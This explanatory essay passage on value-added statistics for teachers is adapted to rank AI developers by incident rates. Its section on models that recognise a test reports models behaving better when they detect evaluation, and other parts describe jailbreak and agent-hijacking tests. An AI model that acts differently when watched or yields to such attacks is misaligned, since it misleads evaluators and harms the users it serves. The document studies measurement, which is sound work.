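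- The gain model, $A_5 - A_4 = \mu_j + e$, credits the teacher with the pupils' average improvement.
- The earlier-score model, $A_5 = \lambda A_4 + \mu_j + e$, estimates how much weight $\lambda$ to give last year's score.
- The pupil model, $A_5 - A_4 = \mu_j + s_i + e$, adds a steady growth rate $s_i$ for each pupil, estimated over several years. A teacher then gets no credit for pupils who always improve quickly.

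Rothstein asked whether fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect fourth-grade results, and all three models failed. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, reprints the figures for the gain model, which come from a sample of about 60,000 pupils who were in fifth grade in 2001:

| Spread of fifth-grade teachers' apparent effects | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
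| On fifth-grade gains | 0.149 | 0.113 |
| On fourth-grade gains | 0.077 | 0.084 |

The impossible effects were half as large as the plausible ones in mathematics and three-quarters as large in reading, probably because schools formed fifth-grade classes partly according to how pupils had done in fourth grade. Because unusual gains tend to reverse, this sorting biases the gain model.

The pupil model needed a less direct test. If schools sort pupils only by their steady growth rates, a pupil's fifth-grade teacher should predict third-grade gains in the same pattern as fourth-grade gains, apart from a constant scaling factor. The two patterns didn't match. Rothstein concluded that policies based on these models would reward and punish teachers who didn't deserve it.

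### Can a sound model fail?

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012) replied with simulated schools in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*. Because they had chosen the teachers' true effects, they could check whether a model that failed the test was actually wrong. They simulated 800 teachers with 20 pupils each and varied how pupils got into their fifth-grade classes. They then tested whether fifth-grade teachers appeared to affect third-grade scores, after adjusting for fourth-grade scores.

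| How pupils got into fifth-grade classes | Test statistic (above 1.11 is a failure) | Correlation of estimated and true effects, adjusted for estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| By fourth-grade score | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| By third-grade and fourth-grade scores | 8.34 | 0.99 |
| By fourth-grade score and fourth-grade teacher | 8.91 | 1.00 |
| By fourth-grade teacher, with new teachers then assigned at random | 2.01 | 0.97 |
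| By a hidden factor that also affected fifth-grade scores | 1.00 | 0.60 |

Four of these six models failed the test even though their estimates were nearly perfect. For example, schools may well sort pupils by third-grade scores because the fourth-grade results often arrive too late. Which fifth-grade teacher a pupil has then predicts the pupil's third-grade score. But if third-grade learning affects fifth-grade results only through the fourth-grade score, a model that adjusts for the fourth-grade score has no bias. Keeping classmates together has a similar effect, since pupils who shared a good fourth-grade teacher end up in the same fifth-grade class.

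Sorting by fourth-grade score alone caused a failure because the test adjusts for that score with a straight line, but the true relationships are slightly curved.

The model with the hidden factor is more worrying because it passed the test even though its estimates were badly wrong. The factor was unrelated to earlier scores, so a test based on them could not detect it.

The size of a placebo effect can also mislead. When Goldhaber and Chaplin assigned pupils at random, the false effects had a spread of 0.129, larger than the true effects' spread of 0.1 but no larger than chance would produce. A later version of the paper, *Assessing the "Rothstein Falsification Test"*, emphasises that large false effects appear even with random assignment.

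Kinsler found that the pupil model's test works very poorly with small classes. He also simulated schools that sorted pupils only by a fixed ability, which the model can handle, and schools that also sorted them by the previous year's luck, which biases the model.

| Pupils per teacher | Sound models that failed | Biased models that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 49% | 47% |
| 50 | 11% | 14% |
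| 100 | 5% | 5% |

The failure rates were almost the same whether or not the model was biased, so a failure carried essentially no information. Rothstein's data had about 11 scores per teacher, which is close to the worst case. Part of the problem was that the scaling factor could take absurd values to make the patterns match. Holding it at a realistic value let the test detect the bias every time, but sound models still failed too often in small samples.

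Kinsler then built a better test and applied it to the same group of North Carolina pupils. The pupil model still failed when he assumed that a teacher's effect lasts forever, but it passed easily when he assumed that only 35% of the effect survives each year, which is close to other estimates (p = 0.87 in mathematics and 0.99 in reading). The result also depends on how one treats random variation in scores. When he assumed that effects vanish after one year, the model passed his test but failed others that allow the amount of random variation to differ more freely. Kinsler distrusts those tests in small samples, with some reason, but the data don't settle the matter.

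Rothstein's evidence that schools sort pupils in ways the simplest models miss has held up fairly well. Goldhaber and Chaplin accept that his test can reveal sorting, but sorting doesn't imply that the estimates are badly biased. They quote Rothstein's own statement that a failure is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias. In Kinsler's simulations with 20 pupils per teacher, the estimates correlated with the true effects at 0.61 in the sound model and 0.57 in the biased one, so the bias made the estimates only slightly worse.

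A failed placebo test is therefore a good reason to look for a cause and measure how much it matters. Random assignment gives more direct evidence on the size of the bias. The next section describes that evidence and a related dispute over a placebo test involving teachers who change schools.

### Do teachers make their pupils taller?

Earlier scores are an awkward placebo because they are so closely tied to later ones. Height is simpler, since hardly anyone believes that a teacher affects it. The height study that Brookings described is *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height* (Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues, 2021). It used records of more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders in New York City from 2007 to 2010, which the city had also used to evaluate teachers. School staff, usually the physical education teacher, measured the pupils' height each year.

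Bitler and colleagues replaced test scores with height in an ordinary value-added model. The model adjusted for age, sex, race, the previous year's height, the number of days between measurements and other facts. In fourth grade, teachers' "effects" on height had a spread of 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and 0.26 for English. Taken literally, this means a teacher one standard deviation above average made her pupils about two-thirds of an inch taller. In fifth grade, the spread for height was 0.21, the same as for English.

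Careless measurement in New York is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a similar pattern appeared in a national survey of kindergarten pupils in which trained assessors measured height.

Sorting could produce such a result if some teachers regularly got children who were about to grow quickly. Bitler and colleagues found little sign of this. About 65% of schools grouped fourth graders into classes by their earlier mathematics scores, but only 10% appeared to group them by height, and 5% would appear to do so by chance. A teacher's estimated effect on height also didn't carry over from one year to the next. The correlation between years ranged from −0.17 to 0.01, depending on the model and grade, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for mathematics.

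The researchers used a permutation test to check whether chance alone could explain the spread. They randomly reassigned pupils to teachers within each grade and year, keeping the number of pupils per teacher the same, then reran the model, and repeated this 499 times. Random reassignment removes any real teacher effect, so the results show how much spread appears by chance.

| Fourth grade | Height | Mathematics | English |
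|---|---|---|---|
| Spread in the ordinary model | 0.218 | 0.286 | 0.256 |
| Average spread after shuffling pupils | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.065 |
| Spread of lasting effects only | 0.000 | 0.163–0.199 | 0.104–0.159 |

The actual spread in height was 0.218, and only 5% of the shuffles gave a spread above 0.06. Teachers don't affect how tall their pupils grow, yet luck in which individual pupils each teacher got could not explain the result.

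The remaining explanation is a shock that affects a whole class for one year. Suppose a school measures one class with their shoes on. Every child seems to have grown an extra inch, and an ordinary model attributes that inch to the teacher. Shuffling scatters the class's 20 or so pupils across many other classes, so the shared error nearly disappears. That is why the real data looked so different from the shuffled data.

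A model can separate such shocks from lasting effects if it has several years of classes for each teacher. The average amount by which teacher $j$'s class in year $t$ differs from the prediction is

$$d_{jt} = \mu_j + v_{jt} + \bar{e}_{jt}$$

where $\mu_j$ is the teacher's lasting effect, $v_{jt}$ is the shock to that year's class, and $\bar{e}_{jt}$ is the average luck of its pupils. Only $\mu_j$ is the same in both years. If the shocks and the luck are independent from year to year, the covariance between a teacher's results in two years equals the variance of $\mu_j$. For height, that covariance was about zero or slightly negative, so the estimated spread of lasting effects was zero. An ordinary model has no separate term for $v_{jt}$, so it adds the shocks to the teacher's effect.

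The model that Chetty and colleagues used also separates out lasting effects, but lets them drift over time. It gave a spread of 0.057 for fourth-grade height, about what shuffling produced.

The mathematics results shrank too, from 0.29 to between 0.16 and 0.20. Teachers seem to have lasting effects on mathematics, but the ordinary model exaggerated how much they differ. School systems seldom use the better model, according to Bitler and colleagues, partly because it needs several years of data and partly because officials want to know how a teacher did this year. The better model treats a real one-year improvement in a teacher's performance as a shock.

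Height was a good placebo for detecting classroom shocks but a poor one for detecting sorting by ability. Most schools grouped pupils by mathematics scores, and a third gave similar pupils to the same teachers every year. Such sorting could bias the mathematics estimates without affecting the height estimates, so the zero estimate for height is little evidence that the lasting effects on mathematics are free of sorting bias.

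### Did the customers bring the low rate with them?

No one has published developer effects to test, so the three tests below are only proposals modeled on the school studies, and all their numbers are invented.

For AI developers, the equivalent of fourth-grade scores is the incident rate that customers had before they joined a developer. Suppose many customers leave one established AI company, some for Developer A and others for Developer B. In their last year with the old company, A's future customers had 0.7 incidents per million sessions and B's had 1.0. A year after the move, the rates are still 0.7 and 1.0.

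A's rate is 30% lower than B's, and a simple comparison would credit A's safety work. But A's customers had the same advantage before A did anything for them, so A inherited all of it. To estimate what A added, one can divide the later ratio by the earlier one:

$$\frac{\theta_A}{\theta_B} = \frac{\text{A's later rate} / \text{B's later rate}}{\text{A's earlier rate} / \text{B's earlier rate}} = \frac{0.7 / 1.0}{0.7 / 1.0} = 1$$

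If A's later rate had been 0.5, the answer would have been 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71, and A would deserve credit for a 29% reduction instead of the 50% that the later rates suggest.

The placebo test should use the same adjustments as the main analysis. If A's customers run fewer software agents and adjusting for this removes the earlier gap, the adjustment passes the test even though the raw rates differ.

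The test needs a lot of data. With 100 million sessions in each group, the earlier counts would be about 70 and 100. The difference of 30 is 2.3 times its standard deviation (√170, or about 13), so the analyst would probably notice it. With 20 million sessions each, the counts would be about 14 and 20, and a conventional significance test would detect the gap only about 18% of the time, so a pass would be very weak evidence.

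Even the larger groups give only a rough estimate of what A added. If all four counts are Poisson, the 95% interval around the ratio of 1 runs from about 0.65 to 1.54, so A could be anywhere from about 35% safer than B to 54% less safe.

The placebo test can give a false alarm when A's and B's customers come from different companies. Suppose all the customers are equally risky, but A's came from a careful company with a θ of 0.7 and B's came from an average one. The earlier rates are again 0.7 and 1.0, so the formula would wrongly remove a 30% advantage that A had earned. This resembles the case of the simulated pupils who shared a good fourth-grade teacher. Comparing customers who left the same company, as in the main example, avoids the problem.

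An unlucky year can have the opposite effect. Suppose both groups normally have 1.0 incidents per million, but A's future customers had 1.4 in the year before they moved, and moved because of it. If both groups then return to 1.0, the formula gives 1.0 / 1.4 = 0.71, which gives A too much credit. Using several earlier years would reduce this error.

The test will also miss anything that changes when customers move. A bank might choose A because the bank is about to start using agents on its payment systems. The bank's past rate would not reveal the new risk, just as earlier scores could not reveal the hidden factor in Goldhaber and Chaplin's simulation.

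### Do the customers have fewer unrelated accidents?

An analyst without access to earlier incident rates could look for an outcome that the developer's safety work can't affect, just as teachers can't affect their students' height. One candidate is customers' unrelated security breaches. A firm that loses fewer laptops and falls for fewer fraudulent emails is probably also more careful about what it lets an AI system do.

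Suppose that, after the usual adjustments, 3 in 100 of A's customers have such a breach each year, compared with 4 in 100 of B's. A didn't prevent those breaches, so the 25% gap suggests that A's customers are more careful in ways the adjustments missed. Some of A's advantage in AI incidents may then come from its customers' care.

One can't just subtract 25% from A's advantage, because careful habits may prevent half of all laptop thefts and hardly any AI incidents, or the reverse. The breach gap shows that customers differ, but one can't tell from its size how much that difference affects AI incidents.

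The placebo should use breaches that A is unlikely to prevent. If A's coding agent also finds and repairs flaws in customers' software, A prevents some break-ins, and using all breaches as the placebo would count part of A's good work as bias. Breaches involving stolen laptops are therefore safer to use than those involving hacked servers. Bitler and colleagues left pupils' weight out of their study for a similar reason, since teachers can influence it through exercise and school meals.

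A placebo can also be too unrelated to the suspected bias to detect it. Neither an AI developer's practices nor its customers' caution affects power cuts at the customers' offices. A's customers could be far more careful than B's and have just as many power cuts, so the analysis would pass the test despite the bias. A useful placebo must be affected by the suspected cause of the bias but not by the developer.

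### Would shuffled labels give the same spread?

A permutation test can show how much developers would appear to differ if they were all equally safe. Suppose twelve developers have 120 recorded incidents in total, and each has enough exposure and hazard that an average developer in its place would have 10. The analyst reassigns the incidents at random, in proportion to each developer's expected number, and recalculates every θ. Over a few hundred repetitions, the typical spread in θ is about 0.32, and one repetition in 20 gives a spread above about 0.42.

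So if the actual spread is 0.35, a ranking of the twelve companies probably reflects mostly luck. Small real differences could still exist, because if the true θs had a spread of 0.2, the estimates would typically have a spread of about 0.37, which is too small to distinguish from the shuffles.

A spread above 0.42 would be hard to explain by independent bad luck, but it wouldn't prove that practices differ. In the height study, the spread was far outside the shuffles even though the true effect was zero. For AI developers, the equivalent of a shock to one class is a single fault, such as a broken test environment, that causes several incidents. If each fault causes three incidents, equally safe developers would typically have a spread of 0.55, and shuffling individual incidents would make that look significant. Shuffling whole faults, with their incidents kept together, corrects this, but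 someone has to work out which incidents share a cause.

Shuffling also fails to reveal a wrong hazard estimate or unequal recording of incidents. If A's customers are less risky than the analyst thinks, or A records a smaller share of its incidents than other developers do, A's θ will look low in the real data and average in the shuffled data. That difference would look like a real developer effect.

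Comparing several years could separate lasting differences from one-year shocks, as it did for height. But a lasting difference can also come from a developer's circumstances. A company that serves cautious hospitals every year will have a steadily low incident rate regardless of its own safety work. AI developers also change their models and procedures so often that a real improvement may last only a year, and it would then be misclassified as a shock.

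Whoever runs these tests could also influence the result by choosing the placebo. If a critic tries 20 independent placebo outcomes on a sound analysis, and each has a 5% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is 64%. A developer could try several and publish only the ones that pass. To prevent this, the analyst could name the placebo and the size of gap that would count as a failure before anyone looks at the data.

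## What can random assignment and changes of developer show?

Random assignment can measure how much error remains after an adjustment. An analyst predicts how much two teachers or two AI developers will differ, randomly assigns pupils or customers to them, and checks how much of the predicted difference appears.

Chetty and colleagues call the missing share the forecast bias. If $\lambda$ is the share of the predicted difference that does appear, then

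$$B = 1 - \lambda$$

(This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the incident rate that had the same symbol earlier.)

Suppose an analyst predicts that a group of customers would have 4.0 incidents per million sessions with Developer B and 2.0 with Developer A (these numbers are invented). The customers let a coin toss decide which company serves each of them. B's half then has 4.0 incidents per million and A's half has 2.8. The analyst predicted a difference of 2 and observed a difference of 1.2, so $\lambda$ is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6 and the forecast bias is 40%. Unless chance played a part, the missing 40% reflects differences between the companies' earlier customers that the adjustment overlooked. Forecast bias is negative when the analyst understates the difference between the companies. For example, an observed difference of 2.4 would give −20%.

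Forecast bias is an average, so errors in opposite directions cancel out. If the analyst predicts a drop of 2 for each of two other pairs of developers, and the actual drops are 3 and 1, the forecast bias is zero even though both predictions were wrong.

### Swapping class lists in Los Angeles

Kane and Staiger (2008) tested predictions about teachers this way in *Estimating Teacher Impacts on Student Achievement*. Principals in Los Angeles drew up class lists for two teachers in the same grade, and had to be equally satisfied with either teacher taking either list. The school district then randomly decided whether to swap the lists. The experiment covered 78 pairs of classrooms and 3,194 pupils over two school years.

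Kane and Staiger had estimated each teacher's contribution from four earlier years of data, so they could compare the predicted gap between the two teachers in a pair with the actual gap between their classes.

| How they estimated the teachers' contributions | $\lambda$ in mathematics | $\lambda$ in English |
|---|---|---|
| Average scores, with no adjustment | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Adjusted for last year's scores | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
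| Compared each pupil with his or her own average over several years | 1.86 | 2.14 |

Unadjusted scores exaggerated the differences between teachers about twofold, while comparing pupils with their own averages understated them by about half. All the models that took account of last year's scores passed, meaning that $\lambda$ was not statistically different from 1.

An unbiased forecast can still be imprecise. Kane and Staiger calculated that perfect knowledge of the teachers would have explained only 42.5% of the variation in the mathematics gaps, because the rest came from luck and differences between pupils. Their best estimates explained 22.6%, or about 53% of that maximum.

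The experiment was also small. *Validating Teacher Effect Estimates Using Changes in Teacher Assignments in Los Angeles* puts the experiment's margin of error at 35% of the predicted effect in either direction. The paper describes a later experiment with 1,591 teachers in six districts, which also found no significant bias and narrowed the margin to 20%.

Both results apply only to swaps that principals would accept. If a principal always gives the most disruptive pupils to one teacher and would refuse to change this, that teacher's class never enters such an experiment. Sorting bias is probably worst in those classes.

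### Teachers who change schools or grades

Chetty and colleagues used staff changes instead of an experiment. In their data, 30% of teachers moved to another grade in the same school the following year, 6% moved to another school in the district, and another 6% left the district.

Suppose a school has three fourth-grade classes and replaces one of the teachers with a new teacher whose estimate is 0.3 higher. If the estimates are right, the average score for the whole grade should rise by 0.3 / 3 = 0.1. Because this method compares whole grades, it doesn't matter how the principal sorts pupils among the three classrooms. For this test, Chetty and colleagues estimated the teachers' contributions without data from the two years being compared.

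On average, scores changed by 97.4% of the predicted amount. The forecast bias was therefore 2.6%, with an upper limit of 9.1%. Repeating the calculation with simpler models showed which adjustments mattered:

| What the model adjusts for | Forecast bias |
|---|---|
| Everything available | 2.6% |
| Only the pupil's own earlier mathematics and English scores | 4.8% |
| Only the pupil's own earlier score in the same subject | 10.2% |
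| Everything except earlier scores | 45.4% |
| Nothing | About 66% |

Without adjustment, the bias is somewhat higher than the 49% and 58% from the Los Angeles experiment, but both methods show that adjusting for earlier scores removes most of it.

The method works only if the timing of staff changes is unrelated to changes in the pupils. Chetty and colleagues think this is plausible because families rarely move house because of a single teacher, and teachers often leave for reasons such as maternity leave or a spouse's new job. They also found that staff changes did not coincide with changes in parents' income and similar characteristics.

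The result applies only to the kinds of moves that happened. For example, if teachers of honours classes never taught ordinary classes, staff changes couldn't show whether the model favoured those teachers.

### Did the pupils change too?

*Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2017), a comment on the study, repeated the analysis in North Carolina and got almost the same result, with a $\lambda$ of 1.03. Rothstein then checked the pupils' scores from the year before they met the new teachers. These should have been unrelated to the staff changes, but when the predicted quality of a grade's teachers rose by 1 unit, its pupils' earlier scores rose by 0.144. Some of the improvement that followed good teachers may therefore have come from better-prepared pupils.

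Adjusting for the pupils' preparation lowered $\lambda$ to about 0.89. Rothstein thought much of the problem came from classrooms that the original analysis had left out because their teachers had no estimate from other years. When he included them and imputed the missing estimates, his preferred figure for $\lambda$ was about 0.85, or a forecast bias of 15%.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, replied that pupils' earlier scores were a faulty placebo test. Teachers' estimates come from past test scores, so the same lucky results can enter both a teacher's estimate and her new pupils' earlier scores. In the New York data, the link with earlier scores fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052 when they excluded teachers who had taught the same pupils the year before. The estimate of forecast bias hardly changed.

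They also objected to how Rothstein had filled in the missing estimates. Guessing an estimate adds error to the predicted change in teaching quality, which lowers $\lambda$ even if the model has no bias. In New York schools with no missing estimates, $\lambda$ was 0.99. This is good evidence, but these schools may have unusually stable staff, since every teacher has an estimate from other years.

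Shared test data can't explain everything Rothstein found. In North Carolina, staff changes also coincided with changes in pupils' ethnicity and poverty. Chetty and colleagues found no such pattern in New York, and they point out that adjusting for these characteristics lowered Rothstein's $\lambda$ by only 3.5 percentage points.

Bacher-Hicks and colleagues repeated the study in Los Angeles with records on more than 58,000 teachers. They found no forecast bias, with a margin of 9% either way, and agreed that the earlier-score test was misleading. They also found that a teacher's results in one school predicted her results in another just as well when the schools' average scores were very different. Two of the three researchers had run the original experiment, so the replication wasn't fully independent, but the data were new.

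The remaining disagreement about forecast bias is fairly small. Chetty and colleagues note that, across the three studies, at least 86% of the predicted differences between teachers were real. A district can still use these predictions to estimate how much scores would rise if it kept its highest-rated teachers, since a forecast bias of 10% reduces the expected gain by 10%.

A teacher facing dismissal needs to know how wrong her own estimate is, and that is much less certain. Let $V(\mu)$ be the variance of teachers' true effects, $V(b)$ the variance of the lasting errors in their estimates, and $C$ the covariance between the two. Rothstein shows that

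$$\lambda = \frac{V(\mu) + C}{V(\mu) + V(b) + 2C}$$

If the errors are unrelated to teachers' true effects, $C$ is zero, and a $\lambda$ of 0.85 implies that the variance of the errors is about 18% of the variance of the true effects. If better teachers tend to get harder classes, $C$ is negative and the errors must be larger to produce the same $\lambda$. Under reasonable assumptions, Rothstein puts the error variance at 10% to 35% of the true-effect variance, so the typical error would be between a third and three-fifths as large as the typical difference between teachers. Without those assumptions, the error variance could be anywhere from 4% to 100% of the true-effect variance.

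Chetty and colleagues reply that changes of staff can't measure these individual errors, and that the errors could exceed Rothstein's range even if forecast bias were very low. Neither side has settled the question. For AI developers, individual errors may matter more than forecast bias, because a regulator judging a dozen companies cares about each one.

Admission lotteries provide a similar test for whole schools, because they assign places at random. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues cite a study in Charlotte, North Carolina, in which conventional estimates of schools' effects correctly predicted the lottery-based results on average. However, *Leveraging Lotteries for School Value-Added* (Angrist, Hull and colleagues, 2017) found that conventional estimates for Boston schools were biased, though still useful for policy decisions.

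### Which part of the developer effect can each design measure?

A teacher's effect comes from one person in one classroom. A developer's effect has at least two parts, which the designs below separate to different degrees:

$$\theta = \theta_m \times \theta_o$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the part that comes from the model's behavior, and $\theta_o$ is the part that comes from how the developer operates the model. Operation includes filters, monitoring, account enforcement (such as banning abusive users) and incident response.

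| Design | What stays the same | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Identical tests on several developers' models | Tasks and setting | $\theta_m$, plus any filters that the testers leave on |
| Random routing of real requests | Users and tasks, on average | $\theta_m$, plus the developers' filters |
| Customers who change developer | The customer | All of $\theta$ |
| One open-weight model on several hosts | The model | Each host's $\theta_o$ |

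Researchers appear to have published results only for identical tests. The other three designs are proposals by analogy with the school studies.

### Identical tests

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. Every model got the same prompts, so case mix could not affect the comparison.

OpenAI (2025) compared two Claude models with four of its own, and the ranking depended on the test. The Claude models were the best at following a business's standing instructions when a user tried to override them. They were worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In tests for invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often but invented more. To rank the two developers overall, a reader would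 have to decide how many refusals are as bad as one invented fact.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios and found that models that did well on one kind of behaviour tended to do well on others. This supports the idea of a general $\theta_m$, although the paper warns that benchmark scores don't reliably predict how models behave in real use.

The same prompts can be harder for one model than for another. For one of OpenAI's tests, people had searched for prompts that broke OpenAI's own models, and the testers then gave Claude the same prompts. Claude's good result is less impressive because nobody had searched as hard for its weaknesses.

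One solution is to equalise the effort that goes into the attacks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation did this in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a study of a Chinese model. In tests of agent hijacking, where hidden text in an email or document tries to take control of an AI agent, it picked the best of 31 public attacks for each model. It also used an automated system to develop new attacks against each one. GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models in the comparison, but fewer than the American ones. (Anyone can download and run an open-weight model.)

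Some gaps are probably too large for the choice of prompts to explain. In 2025, NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models.

Testers also have to decide which safeguards to leave on. OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models, so their results mostly concern $\theta_m$. In its safeguard tests, CAISI left the American developers' filters on and added none to the open-weight models. That matches what someone who downloads GLM-5.2 would get, but it compares $\theta_m$ alone for the open-weight models with $\theta_m$ plus part of $\theta_o$ for the American developers' models.

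It also matters who writes the test. Anthropic built Petri, a tool in which one AI model probes another through simulated conversations. In early tests with Petri, Anthropic found that its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the lowest-risk frontier model, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

### What identical tests leave out

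A test usually ends when the model replies or completes a task. In real use, the developer can still notice a suspicious request, ban the account, warn a victim or repair the fault before it causes more harm.

Steps such as banning malicious users can matter more than the model's behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A's model complies with 5% of malicious requests and developer B's with 4%, so B's model does better in testing. A bans malicious users after an average of 10 requests, and B after 100. In real use, each malicious user then gets an average of 0.5 harmful replies from A and 4 from B, eight times as many.

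Measuring $\theta_o$ requires access to the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside developers, where they could examine how staff check for training errors and could continue their assessment after a model's release. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed how four companies use and monitor AI agents internally, but tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

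### Models that recognise a test

Identical tests compare models fairly only if the models behave the same way during tests as they do elsewhere. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports that Neo Research, a safety lab in Singapore, measured how often models recognised a test and adjusted their behaviour. The figure was nearly 80% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, 60% for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, 39% for Z.ai's GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

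Differences that large could reverse a ranking. Suppose, as an invented worst case, that a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test and otherwise behaves as it would in real use. A model that recognises 80% of tests and misbehaves in 2% of all tests would misbehave 2 / 0.20 = 10% of the time in real use. A model that recognises 17% and misbehaves in 5% would misbehave less often in real use, 5 / 0.83 ≈ 6% of the time, despite its worse test score.

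The problem can also grow during training. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a finding that OpenAI's o3 mentioned being in a test 2% of the time before one stage of training and more than 20% of the time during it. A later version could therefore score better on the same test without behaving better in real use.

More realistic tests should help. Anthropic revised Petri's scenarios by adding specific names and places, removing hints that nobody was watching, and making the opportunities for bad behaviour subtler. But a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them.

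### Random routing

Requests from real users avoid much of this problem. A company whose software offers models from both A and B could send each new task to one of them at random. It should randomise whole tasks rather than single messages.

Serious incidents are so rare that this would take a very large number of tasks. At the rates in the opening example, 4.0 per million with B and 2.8 with A, 10 million sessions with each would produce about 40 and 28 incidents, and the 95% interval for $\lambda$ would run from about −0.2 to 1.4. Matching the 35% margin of the first Los Angeles experiment would take about 53 million sessions with each. For failures a thousand times as common, 53,000 sessions with each would be enough.

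Routing also leaves out much of $\theta_o$. The software company applies its own account rules to all its users, and the developers may not know who those users are. If A's advantage comes partly from banning abusive accounts, routing will remove that part. The drop could then be 1.2 instead of the predicted 2, even if the analyst estimated A's full $\theta$ correctly. The difference would look like forecast bias but would come from the missing safeguard.

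### Customers who change developer

A customer who moves from B to A gets a different model, different filters and a different safety team. So changes in such customers' incident rates can show the whole of $\theta$, much as staff changes did for teachers.

The main danger is that customers may leave after an unlucky year. Suppose A's $\theta$ is half of B's, and every customer who moves would have had 20% fewer incidents the next year anyway. Customers moving from B to A would see their rate multiplied by 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which makes A look better than it is. For customers moving from A to B, the rate would be multiplied by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. Comparing both directions removes the error:

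$$\frac{\theta_A}{\theta_B} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{change on moving from B to A}}{\text{change on moving from A to B}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.4}{1.6}} = 0.5$$

This works only if the return to normal is equally strong in both directions. If customers leave B because of incidents but leave A because of its prices, the second figure becomes 2.0 and the answer falls to 0.45.

Rothstein's objection applies here too, because a company may change developer just as it starts a riskier project. The most useful changes are those the customer didn't choose. For example, a parent company may require all its subsidiaries to use one supplier, or a customer's requests may go to A for a few hours during an outage at B.

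Three other precautions follow from the school studies and the earlier sections:

- The customers should count the incidents in their own logs, because A and B may have different recording shares.
- The analyst should leave out the first few months after a move. In Kane and Staiger's experiment, about half of a teacher's effect was still visible a year later, and customers may likewise keep habits and settings from their old developer.
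- The result may not apply to kinds of customer that never change developer.

### One model on several hosts

Many companies can host the same open-weight model. If two hosts run the same model for the same users and one has fewer incidents, the difference must come from the hosts' filters, monitoring, account rules or technical settings.

To guard against this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that tests through other hosts might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. It also ran a compressed version of the model, because Z.ai appeared to offer that version, and reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check its setup. An analyst comparing hosts would need to take the same care, or they could mistake the effect of a software setting for the effect of a safety practice.

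Hosts also attract different users. A host that never bans anyone will probably attract people whom other hosts have banned. A service that passes requests on to several hosts could assign the requests at random. This would give each host a similar mix of users, but the comparison would again leave out some account enforcement.

This design measures the hosts' work, not that of the model's developer. It could still show how much $\theta_o$ varies between companies, which nobody knows. For developers that run their own closed models, an analyst would have to combine two designs. If the analyst estimated A's $\theta$ at 0.5 times B's from customers who changed developer, and the part due to the models and their filters at 0.7 from random routing, the rest of A's operation would account for a factor of 0.5 / 0.7, or about 0.71. This assumes that both designs cover similar customers and that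 the two parts multiply.

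## How far should a record be pulled toward the average?

Random assignment and changes of developer can reduce bias, but an estimate based on a few incidents is still noisy. Analysts who evaluate teachers deal with noise through shrinkage, which pulls each estimate toward the group average, and pulls more strongly when the estimate is based on less information. Applied to AI developers, shrinkage can rank a company with no incidents behind one with five if there is much less information about the first company.

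### Why extreme records usually belong to small samples

Suppose every developer has the same true rate of 2 incidents per 10 million sessions (the developers in this section are invented). A small developer with 5 million sessions would average one incident. It has a 37% chance of having none and a 26% chance of having two or more, which would make its rate at least twice the average. A large developer with 50 million sessions would average ten incidents. Its chance of having none is about 1 in 22,000, and its chance of a rate at least twice the average is 0.3%. Small developers will therefore tend to fill both ends of a table of raw rates, even though all the developers are equally safe.

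Maps of disease have the same problem. Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, note that the American counties with the highest and lowest recorded cancer death rates tend to be those with few people. They calculated the size of this effect for radon, a radioactive gas, using a survey that covered between 1 and 261 homes per county. They assumed that a county's true radon level was unrelated to the number of homes surveyed, and set a cut-off that would highlight 10% of counties on average. By their formulas, a county with one measured home had a 20% chance of being highlighted, compared with 7% for a county with 261.

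Shrinking the estimates toward the average reversed the error, giving the county with one home a 2% chance of being highlighted and the county with 261 homes a 13% chance. Shrinkage would likewise change a list of the safest AI developers from mostly small companies to mostly large ones.

### How much weight should a developer's own record get?

Let $\lambda$ be a developer's true incident rate, as in the rule of three. The calculation starts from how much true rates vary between developers. A convenient assumption is that they follow a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for positive numbers, whose density is proportional to

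$$\lambda^{a-1} e^{-b\lambda}$$

Its mean is $a/b$ and its variance is $a/b^2$. This is the prior, a description of a developer's likely rate before anyone looks at its record. If the developer then has $y$ incidents in exposure $E$, the Poisson probability of that record is proportional to $\lambda^y e^{-E\lambda}$. Multiplying the two gives

$$\lambda^{a+y-1} e^{-(b+E)\lambda}$$

which is another gamma distribution, with $a + y$ in place of $a$ and $b + E$ in place of $b$. Its mean is the shrunken estimate:

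$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{a+y}{b+E} = \frac{E}{b+E} \times \frac{y}{E} + \frac{b}{b+E} \times \frac{a}{b}$$

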